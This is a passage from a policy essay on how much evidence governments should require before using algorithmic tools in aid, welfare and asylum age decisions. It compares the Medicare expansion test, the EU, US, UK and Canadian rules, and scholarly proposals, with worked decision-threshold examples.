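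Canada's directive does not cover systems in a test environment, and it originally excluded systems from before April 2020. The test exclusion is sensible for shadow mode, but a department should not be able to avoid the directive by calling a use a test once the output affects a real decision.

### Medicare's test for expansion

In 2010, Congress created an innovation centre for Medicare and Medicaid to test new ways of paying for and delivering care, which the centre calls models. The centre cannot turn a pilot into national policy simply by extending it. Section 1115A of the Social Security Act requires the US health secretary to evaluate each model's effects on spending and quality of care, including patient outcomes, and publish the results.

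To expand a model, the secretary must issue a regulation and find that expansion would either reduce spending without reducing quality or improve quality without increasing spending. He must also find that it would not deny or limit anyone's coverage or benefits. Medicare's chief actuary, who works for the agency but has professional independence, must certify that expansion would not increase net spending. Once testing is under way, the secretary must change or end a model if he does not expect it to meet the standard for spending and quality. This is a kind of stopping rule, although the secretary has a lot of discretion in applying it.

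The centre tried about 50 models in its first decade, and only four qualified for expansion. In 2023 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the centre had increased federal spending by $5.4 billion over that period, when it had been expected to save money. Expanding all the models without testing them would probably have cost much more, though critics can reasonably call the tests an expensive way to learn.

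One of the four required prior authorisation, or approval in advance, for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides. The centre tried this in a few states, and evaluators compared those states with others. Spending on the rides fell sharply, with little sign that patients' health suffered, and Medicare extended the requirement nationwide.

In January 2026, Medicare launched a programme called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) in six states. Technology companies use AI software to help review requests for treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes, nerve-stimulation implants and knee surgery for arthritis. Only a clinician can refuse a request. The companies receive a share of the money saved. A doctor can skip the request, but Medicare then pays only after a review. A patient in traditional Medicare can opt out only by moving to a private plan,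 which would probably require prior authorisation for more treatments.

Before a model like WISeR starts, Congress requires the secretary to have evidence of a problem, such as poor care or avoidable spending, but not evidence that the model will solve it. WISeR is planned to run for six years, so many patients could face refusals under it before anyone decides whether to expand it. Software that helps control the cost of public health insurance is also presumed high-impact under M-25-21, and six years in six states would be hard to describe as a pilot of "limited scale and duration".

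The test for expansion will be much harder to pass honestly. Suppose the companies refuse 1,000 treatments that would have cost $5,000 each. Medicare saves $5 million whether 900 of the treatments were wasteful or only 600 were. The actuary certifies only the effect on spending, so the certificate would be the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the evaluators would have to follow the patients who were refused treatment and compare their pain, emergency visits and later operations with those of similar patients in other states. They would also have to count people whose doctors never asked for approval because they expected a refusal.

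The secretary, whose department runs WISeR, will judge whether quality has fallen and whether expansion would limit benefits. The statute bars courts from reviewing that decision. But the evaluation must be public, so anyone could compare his decision with the results.

### Proof of effects and proof of paperwork

| Rules | Main evidence required | Who checks | Pilots | Existing systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
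| EU AI Act | Technical tests and a rights assessment | Mostly the supplier, then regulators | Approval, consent and a time limit | Until 2030 for most public systems |
| US M-25-21 | Tests and an assessment of expected effects | The agency | Exempt if limited and certified | Had to comply by April 2026 |
| UK policy | A published record | The department | Records for live pilots | Covered, but slowly |
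| Canadian directive | A questionnaire and bias tests | The department, with outside review at levels II to IV | Exempt in test environments | Originally exempt if older than April 2020 |
| Medicare statute | Measured effects on spending and quality, before expansion | The secretary and chief actuary | The pilot produces the evidence | Must change or end if not expected to succeed |

Only the Medicare statute makes expansion depend on measured effects on people. Britain's evaluation guidance recommends similar evidence but doesn't require it, and M-25-21 allows a prediction instead. The European and Canadian rules can reveal a biased dataset or a missing appeal process, but a system can satisfy both sets of rules and still leave people worse off than before.

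If a fraud score raised a benefits office's wrongful refusals from 2% to 3%, the office could complete a rights assessment, publish a record, answer a questionnaire and keep a caseworker in charge of every decision, and still not discover the increase. A rule like Medicare's would require someone to look for it before the office extended the score nationwide.

The paperwork is still useful. Federal agencies have to publish inventories of their AI, which is how the public knows that Mobile Fortify's safeguards were unfinished and that the entries for the licence-plate tool disappeared.

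## How high the bar should be in aid, welfare and border decisions

Most of these laws let agencies set their own thresholds, and people who study or campaign about government software disagree about what to require. Some want a controlled comparison to prove that a system is beneficial. Others would accept any system that does better than officials do now, or would expand its use as evidence comes in. Others would rule out some uses no matter how accurate the software becomes.

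### Show a benefit before use

The case for a controlled comparison is that a good prediction can still lead to a bad decision. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a blog post about the working paper that discussed Wisconsin's dropout scores, warns of problems when people "fixate on optimizing prediction accuracy". The working paper calls for designing and judging decision systems as interventions, which means checking whether people fare better with them than without them.

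Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy problems need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs a rain forecast but doesn't need an experiment, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reply in *Against Predictive Optimization* that they looked for real policy problems like this and found none. For example, a court that sets high bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend can make him more likely to do so.

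Age estimation is closer to the umbrella case, since housing a boy among adults doesn't change his age. So accuracy matters more for age estimation than for fraud detection, but it doesn't show how officers will use the estimate.

A more serious objection is that the trial itself may be unethical. Human Rights Watch's *UK Plans AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum* (2025) calls it "cruel and unconscionable" to experiment with unproven technology on a child's legal protections. Supporters of trials can reply that an agency can learn a great deal by running the system in shadow mode and on closed cases before it puts any child at risk. They can add that a rollout without a trial is also an experiment, except that it involves more children and nobody records the results.

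### Do better than officials do now

Coglianese and Lai's *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) asks for "demonstrable improvements over the status quo". They make the argument more briefly in *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), an essay in The Regulatory Review. Critics call software inscrutable, biased and unaccountable, and Coglianese and Lai think the same is true of the brains and procedures that governments already rely on. Officials get tired, forget things and can keep only a few facts in mind at once. They are also slow. In early 2022, the US tax service estimated that it still had as many as 35 million returns from the previous year to process, and planned to hire up to 10,000 people to deal with them.

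Coglianese and Lai require that the agency be able to state its goal precisely and have relevant, recent data. The agency doesn't have to promise perfection, but it must check that the software improves on present practice. It must also plan for accountability and public participation.

This standard is hard to meet because an agency has to know its own error rate before it can show an improvement. The Home Office could not meet it today, since nobody has measured its officers' error rate well.

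The main objection is that present practice may be a poor baseline. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that, across a range of tasks, a well-designed formula that staff can calculate by hand is about as accurate as machine learning. A benefits office that compares complex software only with its overworked caseworkers could miss a one-page points system that would work as well as the software and that claimants could check themselves. Defenders of the standard can fairly answer that a better process helps nobody until someone pays for it, but a points system costs very little, so an office has no good reason to leave it out of the comparison.

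### Let use grow with the evidence

In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (2007), the economist Charles Manski objects to all-or-nothing drug approval. Before the FDA decides on a drug, only the few patients in trials can get it. Afterwards, doctors can prescribe it without limit or not at all. Manski would make the final trials long enough to measure the outcomes that matter to patients, and would let the company sell a limited quantity in the meantime. Each sales licence would last for a fixed period, such as a year, and the FDA would reset the limit as results came in. *Adaptive licensing* (2012) describes a range of similar proposals, all with repeated rounds of data gathering and review.

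To set the limit, Manski uses a rule called minimax regret, which doesn't require an estimate of p, the probability that the treatment works. Regret is the difference between what a planner achieves and what he could have achieved had he known the truth. Suppose an agency uses a new system on a share δ of its cases, with B and H measured per case. If the system fails, the regret is δH. If it works, the agency regrets the benefit it withheld from everyone else, (1 − δ)B. The larger of these is as small as possible when the two are equal, which gives

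δ = B / (H + B).

The agency should use the system on a share of its cases equal to one minus the threshold in the basic rule. If the possible harm equals the possible benefit, that share is half. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it is a tenth.

The share changes as the agency learns. In Manski's example, patients on an existing treatment live for an average of 3.5 of the next five years. Nobody knows anything about the new drug, so the average for patients who take it could be anywhere from 0 to 5 years. The planner gives it to (5 − 3.5)/5, or 30%, of the first year's patients. After a year, 10% of the patients on the new drug have died, compared with 20% of those on the old treatment. Even so, the share dips to 28%, because the deaths have lowered the highest average survival still possible on the drug. The share then rises to 35%, 50% and 98%, and reaches 100% when the five-year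 results are complete.

A benefits office could follow this rule more closely than the FDA could. In slides published by the National Academies, Manski calls partial approval "second-best" because the ideal is to assign all patients at random, and the FDA can only limit sales. A benefits office can assign every claim at random. Manski's model also assumes a fixed population, but he notes that patients who can afford it can leave even a national health service. Claimants can't leave, so the model fits them better than it fits patients, but their inability to leave is also the reason to be wary of using it on them.

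One objection is that two people with identical claims would get different treatment. Manski answers that they would have had the same chance beforehand, as people do with jury service, random airport searches and the Vietnam draft. The blog Healthcare Economist doubts that limited sales make political sense, because it is hard to justify keeping a helpful drug from other patients or selling one that may be harmful. But nobody knows yet whether the drug helps or harms, and limiting sales makes a wrong guess less damaging.

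The formula suggests a stronger reason for caution, which is that partial use gains little when H is much larger than B. If H is 9 and B is 1, an agency that waits can regret at most 1 unit per case. Using the system on a tenth of cases lowers that maximum only to 0.9 and exposes one person in ten to the risk of serious harm. Most of the gain would come from what the agency learned, and it could learn some of that in shadow mode without harming anyone. If H and B are equal, partial use halves the greatest possible regret. Manski's proposal therefore suits extra cash payments much better than decisions about a child's age.

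Regulators can also become lenient once a product is in use. Xu, Lopomo and colleagues cite a review of 46 cancer drug uses that moved from conditional to final approval. Nine of them lacked statistically significant evidence of benefit. Expiring licences help because the seller has to produce new results to keep selling.

### Refuse some uses

Wang and colleagues think people should by default distrust predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them on that basis. They reviewed 387 documents and chose eight systems to study closely, including ones that predict reoffending, child maltreatment and dropping out of college. They checked each system for seven flaws, such as training data from the wrong population, unequal errors between groups and decisions that people can't effectively contest. They found at least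 partial evidence of every flaw in every system.

One court tool was trained on cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that used it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the training data, so judges detained too many people. Another system was meant to find patients with the greatest medical needs but predicted their medical costs. Sick people who have trouble getting care cost less, so the software underestimated their needs.

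Wang and colleagues call such systems "presumptively illegitimate" because they believe these flaws come from the method itself. Developers and agencies could still deploy one, but only after answering 27 questions satisfactorily. The bar would be higher when the consequences are severe, when the system imposes burdens rather than offering opportunities, and when people have little choice. A fraud score that can stop someone's income would therefore need a stronger justification than software that decides who gets extra cash.

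Human officials and written rules have many of the same flaws as software that maximises accuracy. Wang and colleagues' best reply is that writing a rule requires somebody to decide openly what the policy is for, while the software can hide that choice. Much of the evidence is circumstantial, and they chose their eight systems for being consequential rather than typical.

Age estimation seems to fall outside their definition, because a boy's age is a fact about the present. Campaigners against age estimation rely on other arguments. In June 2026, 63 organisations, including the digital rights group EFF, wrote to the minister. Human Rights Watch's *UK* (2026), a statement about the letter, lists concerns about discrimination, inaccuracy, privacy and secrecy. Foxglove (2026) published a statement that there is "simply no way to move ahead with this safely and legally".

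Better software and more openness could address some of these concerns, so the concerns alone don't justify a permanent ban. Jha also raises an objection that would apply even if the software were more accurate. The age decision comes first and determines which protections a young person gets, so Jha fears that using software here would turn a process meant to give the benefit of the doubt into a gate.

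The Home Office replies that the software will give staff greater confidence, but greater confidence helps only when the officer is right. Not all the critics want a ban. According to EIN, the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium accepts that the software could assist first decisions, though it warns of the risks.

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) propose a test for which uses deserve more suspicion even when accuracy is the same. They ask whether the evidence would still be informative in a world without the injustices that shaped it. Camera footage of a robbery would be, but crime figures from a neighbourhood that segregation made poor might not, because without segregation crime would be spread more evenly. If the evidence fails this test, they call for extra caution in using it to punish people.

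By this reasoning, a benefits office should hesitate to investigate people because of their postcode, even if the same postcode would be a fair reason to send them extra cash. Age estimation appears to pass the same test, because faces would still be some evidence of age in a just society. Objections to it therefore have to be based on its errors and on how officers use it.

### Whether a machine's mistake is worse

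Coglianese and Lai's comparison treats a mistake as equally bad whoever makes it. That is true for the boy in adult accommodation, but software repeats its mistakes in a way that officials may not. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 5% of eligible claimants at random, and a second official with the same error rate reviews every refusal. Only 25 in 10,000 eligible claimants then remain wrongly refused. If software wrongly refuses 4% and the office reviews those refusals by simply rerunning it, it will refuse the same people again. That leaves 400 in 10,000 wrongly refused, 16 times as many, even though the software's first decisions were more accurate.

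Officials share prejudices, which makes a second official's opinion less useful. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) points out that software makes identical decisions in thousands of cases, which creates patterns that people can check. An engineer can then correct a mistake for everyone at once. A machine's mistakes are therefore worse than an official's mainly when nobody independent looks for them.

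### What lack of exit changes

The threshold can be higher when people cannot leave, because harm can last longer. Suppose a failing system does a person 9 units of harm over a year, and a working one gains her 1 unit. If she can leave after a month, she loses at most 0.75, and the threshold is 0.75/1.75, or 0.43. If she has to stay all year, it is 0.9. An agency could bring the threshold much closer to 0.43 by checking the results every month and stopping the system as soon as they were bad.

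People's inability to opt out also affects who should have to supply the evidence. Wang and colleagues argue that a decision-maker has more power over people with less choice and must therefore face more scrutiny. That argument would apply even if careful monitoring lowered the threshold to 0.43, because the agency would still be imposing a risk the person had not chosen.

Considering aid, welfare and border decisions separately resolves some of the disagreement about delay. A year's delay can do a hungry family harm that later payments can't undo, but a benefits office loses only money, some of which it may recover. At the border, the Home Office can use the time to reduce its current errors without software.

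### Whether appeals can make up for weak evidence

Khaoya defends the Kenyan health charges on the grounds that people whose bills are too high can appeal. This assumes that they can show the bill is wrong. Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the finished cases, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they got at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they got none.

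Stewart warns that access probably didn't cause most of this difference. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases may find it easier to get evidence. The study also had only 11 finished cases without access, and a single researcher classified them all. Still, the study suggests that explanations are a poor substitute for evidence, because people lost all four cases in which they received detailed explanations without access to evidence.

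An appeal can fail because people don't know why they were refused or can't check the reason they were given. Some people have evidence but nowhere to submit it, and others face reviewers who follow no clear standard. Some win their appeal but still don't get the record corrected.

Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves. Within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, a person could ask to submit up to 50 altered versions of their own data to the version of the software that made the decision. In Stewart's example, an employer's software rejects Maria, who is 58, with a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer must then justify the difference. Maria never sees the code, so the supplier keeps its trade secrets. For fraud detection, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests,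 to make it harder for fraudsters to learn how to avoid detection.

Stewart's idea would also apply to asylum, though Stewart doesn't discuss it. The teenager's representative could submit a second photograph, taken in better light after a night's sleep. If the estimate fell from 19 to 17, the officer would have to explain why the first one deserved any weight. The Home Office would still have to answer for this even if it said that the software only advises. Stewart argues that the agency must explain why the score changed so easily if it influenced the official, and why the agency uses the score at all if it didn't.

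Appeals reduce H, but usually not by enough to make up for weak evidence. Suppose 40% of the people a system wrongly refuses appeal, 70% of them win, and winning repairs all the harm. Appeals then remove 28% of the harm. If H was nine times B, it falls to about 6.5 times B, and the threshold drops only from 0.90 to 0.87. Appeals would have to remove eight-ninths of the harm to lower the threshold to 0.5. Wang and colleagues add that a proper appeals system is expensive, so an agency that provides one may lose much of the saving that made the software attractive.

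### The rule applied to three uses

The basic rule, p > H/(H + B), gives very different thresholds for different uses. All the values below are invented.

An aid agency might use ranking software, instead of village leaders, to choose which 1,000 households receive extra cash. If the software works, 100 more payments will reach poor households, and if it fails, 50 fewer will. If each payment counts as one unit, the threshold is 50/150, or 0.33. But the software needs people's phone records, and the households might put the risk of a leak at 25 units. They bear that risk whether or not the software works, so the benefit (B) falls to 75, the harm (H) rises to 75, and the threshold becomes 0.5.

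A benefits office wants to use software to choose which claimants to investigate, and the office suspends claimants' payments while it investigates them. If the software works, the office saves an extra $50,000 a month. If it fails, the office wrongly suspends payments to 40 more honest people. Correcting each mistake takes $500 of staff time, so the office puts the harm, H, at $20,000 and the threshold at 20/70, or 0.29. The claimants would also count missed rent, debts and distress. If they put the harm at $10,000 each, H is $400,000 and the threshold is 0.89. Software with a 60% chance of working would easily meet the office's threshold but fall short of the claimants' threshold.

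When an officer decides whether to treat someone who claims to be a child as an adult, p is the probability that this particular person is an adult. B is the gain from treating an adult as an adult, such as keeping him out of a children's home. H is the harm of treating a child as an adult. If the ministry counts B and H as equal, the threshold for p is 0.5. If someone speaking for the children puts H at nine times B, the threshold is 0.9.

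| Use | Threshold if the agency sets H | Threshold if the people affected set H |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking households for extra cash | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Flagging claimants for fraud investigation | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Treating a claimed child as an adult | 0.50 | 0.90 |

To change a decision, an age estimate would have to raise the officer's confidence that someone is an adult above the 90% threshold. Suppose an officer is 80% sure that a boy is an adult, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the software also classes him as an adult. If it classes 90% of adults and 30% of children as adults, this result is three times as likely for an adult as for a child. The odds rise to 12 to 1, or 92%, just above the threshold. If poor photographs lead the software to class two-thirds of children as adults, the odds rise only to 5.4 to 1, or 84%, and the officer should still treat the boy as a child. Even 84% is probably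 too high, because the same face may have misled both the officer and the software.

Whether to introduce the software is a separate decision, and high stakes don't always mean a high threshold. If a working tool would keep 20 children out of adult accommodation and a failing one would put 20 more there, H equals B and the threshold is 0.5, however terrible each mistake is. If the purpose is to catch 20 more adults, and failure would misplace 20 more children, the threshold is 0.9 under the nine-to-one weights. The Home Office gives both purposes, so it would need to say how much of each benefit it expects.

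Disagreements about H matter most when H is close to B. Doubling H raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67 if H equals B, but only from 0.9 to 0.95 if H is already nine times B. In the fraud example, the office's and the claimants' estimates of H differ by a factor of 20, which is enough to reverse the decision. An office could get more candid estimates from former claimants, who know how much harm a suspended payment does but no longer depend on the office.

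### Standards for the three settings

The table lists a suggested standard for each use. Each entry comes from the source it names, except those marked "inference", which are based on comparing the rules and arguments of different fields.

| | Extra cash for poor households | Fraud flags | Treating a claimed child as an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum evidence | Coglianese and Lai: a demonstrable improvement on the present method | Inference: a shadow-mode test that includes randomly chosen claimants, then a trial large enough to detect a rise in wrongful suspensions | Inference: a shadow-mode test on disputed cases, then evidence that officers misjudge fewer children with the software than without it |
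| Who supplies it | SAFE AI framework: the organisation that uses the system | Wang and colleagues: the developer and the agency | Inference: the ministry and its supplier |
| Who judges it | Inference: an outside panel, like the expert board that Manski proposes for drugs | Inference: an auditor with no share in the savings | Inference: a body outside the ministry that includes child protection experts |
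| What replaces consent | Inference: a way to qualify without giving phone records | Stewart: the right to test the score through a licensed representative. Inference: payments continue during the investigation | Inference: an independent guardian, a second photograph, and a social worker's assessment before any move to adult accommodation |
| When use must stop | Inference from Manski's fixed-term licences: when permission expires and the results don't justify renewing it | Inference: when wrongful suspensions exceed the old rate by a margin fixed in advance | Inference: when the share of children misjudged in any major group exceeds a limit fixed in advance |
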